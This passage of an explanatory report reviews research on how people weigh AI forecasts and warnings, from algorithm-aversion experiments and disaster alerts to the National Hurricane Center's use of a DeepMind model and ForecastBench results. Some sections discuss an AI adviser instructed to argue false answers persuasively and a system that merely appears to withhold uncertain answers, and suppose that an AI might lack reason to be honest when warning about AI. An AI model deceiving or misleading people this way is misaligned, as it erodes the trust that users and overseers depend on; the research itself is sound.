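The two sets of findings are compatible, because participants in the 2019 experiments had never seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the 2015 studies, too, people who had seen no results either preferred the model or were indifferent. People's choices also depend on whose forecast the algorithm is compared with. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 new participants, none of whom had seen any forecasts. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% did so when the alternative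 was their own. Apparent distrust of machines is therefore partly trust in oneself. The ministers will compare the AI's 10% with their own feeling that the next five years are fairly safe, as well as with what human experts tell them.

People can also favour a machine over a person and still give its advice too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen participant, and the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 participants. People gave the human advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34. Someone who hears one stranger's guess usually does best by averaging it with their own, a weight of 0.5, and the combined judgment of 314 people deserves much more than that.

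Outcome feedback, meaning learning whether advice was right in time to use that knowledge, explains much of when each pattern appears. Nobody can get it for a forecast of catastrophe before deciding what to do, so the warning itself resembles the advice in the 2019 experiments. But the ministers may have seen the same system wrongly predict an election or miss a rise in interest rates, which would make them more like the disappointed participants of 2015.

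### Professionals and expert advisers

Logg and colleagues also recruited 70 US national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors, and compared them with 301 members of the public. Both groups guessed the man's weight and estimated the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The advice on these events came from a forecasting tournament, and participants learned either that an algorithm had produced it or that it was the forecasters' average.

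Members of the public gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either algorithms or people, so they were not especially hostile to machines. After hearing the algorithm's advice, they forecast less accurately than the public did. That result rests on only three events, and on the sanctions question the advice was poor, since the algorithm gave a 12% chance and the sanctions came two days before the deadline. The professionals' general reluctance to take advice is more useful here, because they resemble ministers and their advisers more than the other participants do. It suggests that ministers and advisers might discount the AI's 10%, and that a panel of human superforecasters would also struggle to persuade them.

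In most of these experiments the human adviser was an ordinary participant or a group of them. A machine may do worse against a recognised expert. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, showed 285 American adults advice on problems such as debt and investment. They kept the facts, figures, recommendation and core reasoning the same but wrote each piece in three styles: the neutral analysis of an AI assistant, the structured, principle-based manner of a certified financial planner, and the chattier style of an online forum. Participants preferred the planner's version to the AI's on nine of ten measures, including trust and willingness to rely on the advice. The differences were small to moderate, from 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations.

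The planner's version still scored higher on eight of the ten measures when no label gave the source, so the writing itself accounted for much of the preference. But when Kapadia and colleagues presented the AI's text as an expert's, its ratings for overall quality rose by 0.47 standard deviations compared with the same text unlabelled. These were ratings of short texts about somebody else's money, so they may not predict what people would do with their own. Still, they show that having an AI write like a human expert is an easy way to make its warning more acceptable, but this would not make the forecast more accurate.

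### Why uncertainty can favour the human

A forecast of catastrophe is far more uncertain than an estimate of a man's weight, and some evidence suggests that people turn away from algorithms when events are hard to predict. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity*, ran nine studies with 4,820 participants. They proposed that this happens because each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. As Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* explains, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by 2 feels bigger than that between missing by 10 and missing by 12.

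Suppose a miss feels as bad as the square root of its size. An algorithm that always misses by 4 then has an average badness of 2. A human who is exactly right half the time and misses by 10 the other half has a larger average error, 5, but an average badness of only about 1.6. People who judge errors this way will choose the human, accepting worse answers on average for the chance of a perfect one.

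Dietvorst and Bharti gave participants forecasting tasks with different amounts of built-in randomness and let them choose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. More randomness lowered everyone's chance of a perfect forecast, including the algorithm's. As it increased, more participants chose to rely on themselves, even among those who recognised that the algorithm was better on average. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*, Dietvorst and Bharti concluded that waiting for better technology will not persuade people to use algorithms in unpredictable fields.

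Dietvorst and Bharti's account suggests a particular disadvantage for probability forecasts. If an AI gives a 10% chance of catastrophe, its forecast will not look exactly right whether or not one occurs. If the AI's estimate is correct, an expert who flatly says there will be no catastrophe has a 90% chance of looking perfect. Someone drawn to near-perfect answers would prefer the expert. Dietvorst and Bharti did not test forecasts of this kind, so this is an extrapolation. Chicago Booth also reports Dietvorst's view that people may be more patient with systems that learn, because they can imagine such systems becoming nearly perfect, though he had not tested this.

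### What hundreds of experiments show together

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants in a meta-analysis. They argue that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and see no need to tailor the answer to an individual's circumstances. Where both conditions held, responses to AI were 0.27 standard deviations more favourable than responses to humans. Where either was missing, they were 0.50 standard deviations less favourable. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

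A national warning of catastrophe does not need to be tailored to one person's circumstances, so on this account the ministers' response should depend mainly on whether they think the AI is better than human experts at forecasting such events. The 2015 result fits this account if people think an algorithm is less capable after watching it fail. The account is less useful for predicting what the ministers would conclude, because few of them can have a settled opinion on how well AI predicts things that have never happened.

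*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) reviewed two decades of experiments on consumers, with 440 measured effects and 76,142 participants. On average, people were mildly averse to AI, by 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion was stronger in areas such as transport and public safety, which could make people less likely to believe an AI's warning of catastrophe. However, it had shrunk almost to nothing in the most recent years, particularly in judgments of competence, and it was smaller in more realistic studies. Results from the 2010s may therefore exaggerate how much people today would discount a warning because it came from a machine.

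The two reviews disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found people more favourable to physical robots than to algorithms without a body, while Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots. Such a large disagreement between reviews of similar size is a reason not to read much into either average. The averages may also be a poor guide to how the ministers would respond, since they are not choosing a product.

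### Disaster warnings

These tasks differ greatly from judging a warning of unprecedented catastrophe. A participant who ignored good advice about airline passengers lost a dollar at most. None of the advice challenged anyone's worldview or required a sacrifice, and nobody had to defend a decision to colleagues or voters. Experiments on disaster warnings are more comparable, although they deal with familiar dangers and precautions that people already understand.

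*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* describes two online experiments with 599 residents of China. Participants trusted warnings from the government more than warnings from AI. When both gave the same warning, trust rose further, and so did participants' intention to protect themselves. A government warning differs slightly from a human expert's, because it carries the authority of a familiar institution that can organise a response. The result may not hold in countries where people trust their government less.

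The extra trust people place in matching warnings from an AI and a government is misplaced if the government has merely passed on the AI's forecast. People who receive both alerts on their phones usually can't tell whether it has.

When the experiments gave people conflicting warnings, anticipated regret became important. People imagined how they would feel if they made the wrong choice, and they tended to follow the more severe warning. This makes sense for most disasters, because leaving home for a flood that never comes wastes a day, while staying for a real one can be fatal. For the same reason, people might follow an AI's warning even if they trusted the AI less than the official who contradicted it.

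Anticipated regret is less likely to make people act on a warning when precautions are expensive. If the ministers' only effective response were to halt a large industry for several years, they could easily imagine regretting the halt, and the inquiry that would follow, if the danger proved imaginary. The Chinese experiments measured how ordinary residents responded to disaster warnings and cannot show how people would weigh two severe regrets against each other.

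Suspecting that AI was involved can also make people trust a messenger less. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, an experiment on climate change, found that people trusted the source of a message less if they suspected that AI had made its picture of a disaster, or if a label told them so. They also felt that the message threatened their freedom more, and this feeling was linked to less willingness to make sacrifices. The effect could be smaller for an honestly labelled AI forecast, because people may see an artificial picture as a trick when it looks like a photograph, and a forecast does not. But a government that illustrated an AI's warning with AI-made scenes of destruction would risk losing trust.

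### Life-or-death advice from robots

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with much higher imagined stakes, which made Colin Holbrook worry about overtrust. In the first, 135 participants controlled a simulated armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot, either in the room or on a screen, then agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

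The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and stressed that the decision was theirs. They still changed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where it disagreed, and kept their answer in 98.8% of the cases where it agreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of rounds, but only 53.8% of their final answers after a disagreement were right. Whether the robot was physically present made no difference. In a second experiment, with robots on screens, the most humanlike robot had only slightly more influence than the least humanlike. UC Merced reports that people changed their minds about two-thirds of the time even when the robots were box-like.

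The published rates imply that, when the robot disagreed, participants abandoned about 72% of their wrong answers and 53% of their right ones, so they evidently had some sense of which memories were accurate. Giving way was therefore weak evidence that the robot was right, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 (0.72 divided by 0.53). Yet the robot was right in only about a third of the cases where participants gave way.

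Holbrook's participants gave way more when they were unsure. Those who stuck to their answer against the robot had started with an average confidence of 66%, compared with 49% for those who changed it. This need not conflict with Dietvorst and Bharti's finding, which looks like the reverse, because the two experiments involved different kinds of uncertainty. Holbrook's participants doubted their own memories. In the tasks with built-in randomness, the outcome was hard for anyone to predict, but people could still believe in their own hunches. A minister who admits to knowing nothing about the danger may therefore defer to the AI, while one with a firm view of the future may not, however uncertain that future is.

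Participants who thought the robot intelligent were also more likely to follow it. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that people deferred at least partly because they thought it competent, not just out of politeness or obedience. But these experiments had no human adviser. A confident stranger might have changed just as many minds, so the results cannot show that people defer more to a machine than to a person.

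Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, compared advice from a robot with advice from a human. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked on command exercises with an assistant, which was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for 21. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which every option would kill between four and six million people. After they chose, the assistant recommended in writing the option with the fewest deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians to save soldiers. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot (49%) and 10 of the 21 with a human (48%) shifted their choice.

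The groups were so small that, despite the near-perfect match, the true difference could be about 25 percentage points in either direction. A more revealing result may be that 28 of the 30 cadets who had shifted their choice shifted it again when the assistants gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians. About half of the 30 ended where they had started. Similarly, a cabinet that accepts an AI's warning might accept another adviser's reassurance the next day. However, the cadets were making a moral choice with known consequences, whereas ministers would first have to decide whether the danger was real.

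### Officials and radiologists

In an experiment reported in *Risk Analysis*, Zhong and Xu gave 322 Chinese emergency officials a recommendation from an AI. They varied whether the AI's reasoning matched the way officials think about such problems and whether it expressed emotional empathy. Matching reasoning made officials much more likely to adopt the recommendation, while empathy had a weaker effect. They attribute the effect of matching reasoning to officials' worry about blame in a crisis, since familiar reasoning gives them a rationale they can defend afterwards.

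This supports the people who want an AI's reasoning to be legible, but an official who wants a defensible rationale may care less about whether an argument is sound than about whether it will look sensible to a superior. The right bureaucratic form would help a poor recommendation too. And a warning of something unprecedented is likely to need reasoning that officials have never used before. The experiment compared AI recommendations only with one another, so it does not show whether the officials would have preferred a human's.

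PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, reports that emergency managers are often sceptical of AI at first but become much more willing to adopt it once they have used it. However, accepting an AI's forecast is a bigger step than using AI to draft and check messages.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of radiologists at work. In one, experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct advice from an AI, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, and those who dismissed it were more likely to be wrong. Novices were easier to mislead with bad advice. In another, radiologists in two of three hospital departments found reconciling the AI's findings with their own so tiring that they began to ignore the AI. A minister's advisers could likewise ignore an AI's warning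 if it came with several hundred pages of supporting argument.

One response to this problem is to spare experts some of the work. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares two designs mathematically. In the first, an AI reports a calibrated probability, and the user decides whether it is high enough to act on. If a false alarm would cost F and a missed danger would cost M, the user should act when the probability is at least

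F / (F + M)

If a missed danger would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 5%, so a 10% chance justifies action. In the second design, the developer builds this weighting into the system, which can then recommend whether to act. Gans shows that under fairly general conditions the first design, which reports the probability, is at least as good because it preserves information that different users may need. The second can be better when people find it too hard to use the probability properly.

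The second design has a serious drawback for warnings of catastrophe, even though the radiologists' fatigue is a reason to favor it. The developer would decide how many false alarms a country should tolerate to avoid one disaster. Ministers who disagreed with that judgment might reject the warning without ever learning that they agreed with the estimated probability of disaster.

### Advisers that sometimes decline to answer

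An AI can also reduce the load by staying silent on some questions, and developers are working on systems that do this when they are unsure. Wolczynski and colleagues tested how people respond to such a system in an experiment where 455 participants each made eight decisions about personal finance. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. For some, the AI always gave a recommendation. The others were told that their AI would give advice only when it was likely to help, and on two of the middle four questions it replied that no advice was available. Participants never found out which answers were right, and in this respect the experiment resembles a forecast of catastrophe.

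The last two questions served as the test because both groups received advice on them. Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skill most highly, 38.2% of responses followed the AI's recommendation if it had always given advice, compared with 53.3% if it had sometimes declined. For everyone else, the figures were 73.4% and 68.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues found that the self-rated experts were less tired by the AI that sometimes declined, and they think this made those participants more willing to listen.

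Part of the gain may come from an irritating habit of the other adviser, which on two questions recommended switching to a different option even when the participant's choice was equally good. The "experts" were also ordinary people who thought highly of their own financial skill, and they may differ from officials with real experience. Still, confident people are the hardest to advise in most of these experiments, and a gain of 15 percentage points among them is substantial. A self-assured minister might be more willing to listen to warnings from an AI forecaster that openly declined questions it could not answer well.

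But Wolczynski and colleagues chose the silences in this experiment at random, to measure the effect of selectivity on its own, so being selective did not make the advice any better. A developer could therefore win over confident listeners with a system that only appeared to decline the questions it was likely to get wrong. The ministers could guard against this by asking for the system's private forecasts on the questions it had declined and checking whether they were less accurate than the published ones.

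## How a track record earns trust when outcomes are seen

Scott Alexander's hope that AI forecasters will earn belief depends on people watching their forecasts come true. In many experiments on advice, participants never learned who had been right. Two recent sources of evidence involve people who did: conversations between volunteers and AI advisers whose accuracy the experimenters controlled, and the US National Hurricane Center's adoption of a Google DeepMind model that now influences where Americans prepare for a storm.

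### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn how reliable an adviser is. Participants first answered 30 tricky two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether the Earth is smoother, for its size, than a billiard ball. They got only about half right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

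In the first four conversations, the adviser established a track record by arguing for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers chose.

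In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students never saw it. Both experiments ended with a question that the participant had felt unsure about. The third was a harder test of the adviser's influence. It randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not, and it ended with a question that each student had answered correctly with high confidence (95% on average), so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. The table shows the share of people who switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

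| Participant's view of the fifth question | Saw correct answers? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

For people who did not see the answers, an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four was not detectably more or less persuasive than one that had been right every time. The gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be due to chance.

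Four results are a lot of evidence in a quiz like this. Someone who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of getting four two-choice questions right, so a perfect score is 16 times as likely from an adviser who is always right as from one who guesses. An adviser who is always wrong is just as useful as one who is always right, because the listener can choose the other answer. Yet 61% of the unsure participants followed such an adviser after watching it fail four times. The researchers estimate that people that unsure might have switched answers about 40% of the time anyway, but these participants had rated the adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so they had noticed the bad record and only partly acted on it.

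Some participants in the third experiment had no conversation with the AI and saw only a one-line message giving its answer. These messages persuaded 17% of people overall, compared with 42% for conversations. When people could see the results, a good record still raised the share who switched from 6% to 25%. The record seems to work much as it would for any signal that has proved reliable, without rapport. If so, a good record could also make a bare forecast of 10% more persuasive, though the ministers might find the forecast easier to ignore than an AI they could question.

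### Trust that starts high

Jones and colleagues found that people trusted the AI from the start. They had expected something similar to Alexander's account, in which the public starts out doubtful and is gradually persuaded. In the fourth experiment, 83% of those who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation adopted its answer, before it had any track record. After four correct answers the figure was 90%, which was not a statistically significant rise. A comparison that better matched the share of true claims showed a rise from 74% to 90%, but the researchers had not originally planned that analysis.

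On this evidence, a good record mostly preserves the trust people already have, while a bad record removes that trust if people see it. Dietvorst and colleagues found much the same with their statistical model. A government may therefore be confident in an AI forecaster only because nobody has checked its forecasts.

People who could not see the answers were still somewhat able to tell the AI's true claims from its false ones. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when they initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 81% of its true claims and 48% of its false ones. But those who had resisted false claims were no more sceptical on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude, without some outside confirmation, that the AI was unreliable.

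The fourth experiment also compared AI with human advisers. It used a newer model, GPT-5, and adults recruited online, all of whom saw the correct answers. Participants ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of conversations and with a human in 65%. A good record also helped the AI more than it helped human advisers. When the AI had always been right, 90% switched to its answer, compared with 55% when it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

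This supports machines over experts less strongly than it seems to, because the human advisers were other participants, who often knew little about the subject and had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them. In about half the conversations, that answer was the opposite of their own. Some supported true answers with invented facts, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall, which may have lost them the trust they had earned by being right. A panel of superforecasters would presumably do better.

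### A good record and a false answer

In the third experiment, the 67% who followed the reliable adviser gave up a correct answer to the fifth question for a false one. The adviser had given four true answers before arguing for the false one. Its good record made the false answer about three times as persuasive as it was from an adviser with a bad record.

A track record is good evidence of competence but weaker evidence of honesty, because a source can be truthful until it has a reason not to be. An AI system, or the company behind it, might have such a reason when it gives a warning about AI. The ministers would need to ask whether the source's incentives have changed since it earned its record.

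Watching an adviser fail does not show people why it failed. In the first experiment, people who had met the always-wrong adviser rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. In fact, the researchers had told the adviser to mislead participants. The cause matters because a dishonest forecaster will err in whichever direction suits it, while an incompetent one's errors may go in any direction.

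### Whether the truth is easier to defend

If true claims were reliably more persuasive than false ones, people would need track records less. Jones and colleagues found that truth helps only in some circumstances. They pooled 677 disagreements from all four experiments in which the truth of the AI's claim did not depend on its record. The AI persuaded people 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong.

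Nearly all of this advantage came from people who were already confident. The researchers estimate that arguing for a true claim raised the AI's success rate by about 1 percentage point when a participant was 50% confident, and by about 17 points at 90%. People who were confident and right were hard to talk out of their answers, but people who were unsure, as the ministers are, accepted a false claim about as readily as a true one. Confidence is also unreliable protection, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

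True claims were more persuasive than false ones only in conversation, where people could ask questions and expose weak arguments. In the fourth experiment, arguing for the truth also seemed to help human advisers more than the AI. Humans succeeded 65% of the time with true claims and 33% with false ones, compared with 78% and 63% for the AI, though the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant. Jones and colleagues add that the true answers were also the ones the AI would have given if nobody had told it what to argue. It may just be better at defending its usual answers. If so, the advantage of arguing for the truth would disappear on any subject where those answers are wrong.

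Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for accuracy, and each participant met the adviser only five times, in a single sitting. The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university, and the older participants in the fourth all saw the correct answers, so the finding about missing feedback rests entirely on students. Questions such as how smooth a billiard ball is had no bearing on participants' jobs or beliefs about the world. These conditions probably made participants easier to persuade than ministers would be. The finding that seeing outcomes matters is more secure, because it appeared when the researchers compared the first two experiments and again when they assigned people at random in the third.

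### A new model at the National Hurricane Center

Hurricane forecasters learn within days how accurate their forecasts were. The National Hurricane Center, part of the US National Weather Service, issues a forecast every six hours for each storm in its area, covering its track (the path of its centre) and intensity (the strength of its winds) up to five days ahead. Forecasters consult many computer models but write the official forecast themselves.

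Most older models solve physical equations for the movement of the atmosphere, while the AI models learn patterns from decades of past weather. Before any of the AI models influenced an official forecast, researchers tested them on storms that were already over. *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (DeMaria, 2024) applied the Center's scoring procedure to several early AI models, using storms from 2023. They predicted tracks about as well as the best existing models. Adding them to the Center's usual average of models cut track errors by up to 11% at longer range, which is more than five years of normal progress. The AI models' intensity forecasts were worse than simple extrapolation from past storms and current conditions.

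The Center then worked with Google DeepMind on a model designed for hurricanes. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett, the Center's science and operations officer at the time, says staff and outside partners tested the AI tools before using them in any operational decision. The DeepMind model was still experimental during the 2025 season, and forecasters began to consult it alongside their other models as they gained experience with it. Hogsett calls 2024 and 2025 a period of "learning and building trust".

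### Scoring against a forecast with no skill

After each season the Center compares every forecast with its best estimate of what the storm did. A raw error is hard to interpret, because some storms move steadily and others wander. The Center therefore also scores a deliberately simple model, which knows how past storms behaved and how the present one is moving but nothing about the surrounding atmosphere. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, treat this model as having no skill and measure others by how much they improve on it:

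skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

A score of 100% means a perfect forecast, and 0% means one no better than the baseline. Forecasts worse than the baseline get a negative score. For Atlantic storms in 2025, the baseline's average track error two days ahead was 191.0 nautical miles. The DeepMind model's was 41.4, and the official forecast's was 49.2. Their skill was therefore

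- DeepMind: 100 × (191.0 − 41.4) / 191.0 ≈ 78%
- Official: 100 × (191.0 − 49.2) / 191.0 ≈ 74%

The Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025. The comparison with DeepMind uses fewer of them, because the model was not available for the first two storms and because many storms did not last long enough to test a five-day forecast. These are the average track errors, in nautical miles:

| Hours ahead | Forecasts compared | Baseline | Official | DeepMind |
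|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 193 | 41.0 | 20.4 | 19.6 |
| 48 | 135 | 191.0 | 49.2 | 41.4 |
| 72 | 103 | 293.5 | 81.4 | 66.5 |
| 96 | 78 | 377.2 | 113.9 | 111.7 |
| 120 | 59 | 428.8 | 168.5 | 173.1 |

Cangialosi and colleagues describe the AI as slightly better than the official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. That is a fair description of skill, where the AI led by 4 percentage points at two days. But its two-day error in distance was 16% smaller, which can matter to a town near the edge of the danger zone. The AI and the official forecasts were about equal on intensity.

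Hogsett says in the interview that the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model. The Center's own figures for tracks in 2025 do not fully support this, and anyone can check because the Center published them. The Center also reported that its two-day track error was 53.4 nautical miles, slightly above its official target of 52.

The season's 193 forecasts are weaker evidence than 193 independent ones would be, because they came from about eleven storms, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to share mistakes. Five days ahead, the AI was slightly less accurate than the official forecast in the Atlantic, but in the eastern Pacific its average error was 87.3 nautical miles, compared with 111.9 for the official forecast. Two more seasons might show that either result was luck.

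### From Hurricane Melissa to Hurricane Isaias

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds that tied the record for an Atlantic storm at landfall. It killed 93 people across the Caribbean. Reinhart explains in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* that its path was especially hard to predict because the winds that normally steer a hurricane were weak and the models disagreed widely. DeepMind's track forecasts were the best of any model and about as good as the official ones, or slightly better. The official forecasts beat every model on intensity up to four days ahead and gave Jamaica nearly three days' notice that a Category 5 hurricane would hit.

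Hogsett is wary of judging a model by one storm and mentions that older models did better on others. The AI's performance over the whole season is a better reason to trust it than its dramatic success with Melissa. Still, if it had failed badly on the deadliest storm of the year, it would have been hard to defend, however good its average.

By the next summer, forecasters were citing the model openly. In August 2026, the National Hurricane Center wrote that its track forecast for a storm called Iselle was very close to those from DeepMind's model and the center's own weighted combination of models. The AI's lead was also growing. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, up to 6 September, the AI's five-day track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's, while its intensity forecasts remained about as accurate as the official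 ones.

Hurricane Isaias was a more public test that October. Older models first predicted that it would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's put it near the Florida Panhandle. On the morning of 7 October, the Center moved its official track east but kept it west of the AI's, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). It also issued coastal watches, partly because some models showed a stronger, faster storm to the east. That night, the Center gave extra weight to DeepMind's model and the weighted combination in its forecast. Two days later, Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, with winds of 105 miles per hour.

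*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes early scoring by the weather company HurriLab. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of Isaias's landfall to within a few hours and came closest on location. The leading physics-based models were too far west and at least a day late. Michael Brennan, director of the National Hurricane Center, said in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) that the official blend of models had predicted the storm's strength better than DeepMind's model did.

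Residents of Destin received watches and warnings from the Center, whose forecasters had already decided how much weight to give DeepMind's model, so residents didn't have to decide whether to trust it. Forecasters could increase that weight gradually, because they can move the official track part of the way towards a model's. Lowry explains that models can swing back and forth from one run to the next, as DeepMind's did early on for Hurricane Lowell. The Center will give up some accuracy to avoid sudden changes, because people planning an evacuation need a steady forecast.

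The forecasters came to rely on the AI without fully understanding it. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that this makes meteorologists "a little uncomfortable", because they like to know why an answer is right. Advocates of legible reasoning would share that discomfort, but the model's good record was enough to give it influence, at least with experts who could overrule it.

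### What made the record worth trusting

The Center had plenty of forecasts to learn from, and the longest took only five days to check. A government that consulted an AI about events a few weeks away could build a similar record, though more slowly. Live forecasts are especially valuable because nobody knows the answers when they are made. EconoTimes cites a test on past storms from 2023 and 2024 in which the DeepMind model's average five-day error was 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for a leading European physics-based system. In the Atlantic in 2025, the AI's live five-day error was about 320 kilometres, almost the same as a related European model's. The two comparisons cover different storms and oceans, so the live result doesn't show that the earlier test was wrong, but a forecaster would want to see both.

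Everyone had also accepted the scoring method before the AI arrived. The no-skill baseline dates from work published in 1972, so nobody could have designed it to favor DeepMind. The Center compares models only on forecasts that all of them made, so a model can't gain an advantage by skipping the hard ones. Comparison with rivals may also explain why visible mistakes did less damage here than in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues. Forecasters were comparing an AI that missed by 41 nautical miles with rivals that missed by more, not with a perfect forecast.

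Scoring track and intensity separately also mattered. Lowry says the AI model developed by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted tracks very well in 2025 but did worse than the simple baseline on intensity, because it badly underestimated how strong storms would become. Someone who trusted its intensity forecasts because its track forecasts were good could have prepared for a much weaker hurricane than the one that arrived. The model's developers introduced a partial correction in August 2026.

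It is less clear that the scorer is neutral. The Center writes the official forecasts, scores them, and decides after each storm what the true track was. It also helped develop the DeepMind model and gives the company regular feedback. Some of the outside scorers also have ties to the Center. James Franklin, who compiled the 2026 figures, is a former branch chief there, and Hogsett left to found HurriLab after leading the Center's adoption of AI. Still, the Center had an obvious reason to prefer its own forecasts, so its report that a machine had beaten them is more believable. The Center also publishes its errors and methods. An AI company that scored its own forecasts and published only a summary would deserve much less trust.

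A track record belongs to a particular version of a model, and AI developers replace their models often. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) compares DeepMind's newer system with a near-copy of the one that did so well in 2025. The new system's track and intensity forecasts were slightly but consistently more accurate. However, its range of possible outcomes for a storm's intensity and size tended to be too narrow, more so than its predecessor's. This overconfidence could lead people to dismiss a severe outcome as nearly impossible, and a user who relied on the old model's record might have missed it.

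Finally, hurricanes are a familiar kind of event. The AI learned from thousands of past storms, and even Melissa, though extreme, had many precedents. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) cites evidence that AI weather models have done poorly on record-breaking weather and severe tropical cyclones, which raised the concern that they succeed only in conditions well represented in their training data. In its own tests, however, the AI models already in operational use outperformed a leading physics-based system by a wider margin near cyclones than across the globe. But the researchers could run those tests only because severe cyclones, though rare, keep happening.

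## Whether a record on ordinary questions supports a warning of catastrophe

DeepMind's hurricane model earned its influence by forecasting hurricanes, but an AI that warns of an unprecedented catastrophe will have earned its reputation on other subjects, such as elections, interest rates and ceasefires. Some forecasters already treat success on those subjects as a reason to ask AI about catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) cites the models' accuracy on ForecastBench to support using AI for the Institute's catastrophe dashboard. Whether this record should reassure the ministers depends on how good it is and how similar its questions are to theirs.

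### Parity with superforecasters

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions apply standard templates to series such as share prices, and market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and often concern one-off events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. AI had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. A system from the company Cassi AI now also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI had done before.

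According to Harford, by October the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 on the benchmark's percentage scale, the best AI scored 68.8, and ordinary people averaged 62.8. A score of 68.9 is much better than guessing but far below what someone who knew the outcomes would get. A forecaster could earn it by giving a 68.9% chance to one set of events, all of which happened, and a 31.1% chance to another set, none of which did.

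The Institute cautions that it found no clear difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters, but did not show that they are equally accurate. Its test gave a p-value of 0.41, which means that if they were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one it saw about 41% of the time. The uncertainty ranges also overlap a great deal. The Institute last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that those forecasts share no questions with the newest models', so the Institute has to adjust every score for the difficulty of the questions. It says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

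The human sample is also small. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, reports that 39 superforecasters gave their forecasts on a single day in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions had been settled by August 2026. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but on 19 November Alexander was still citing the July result.

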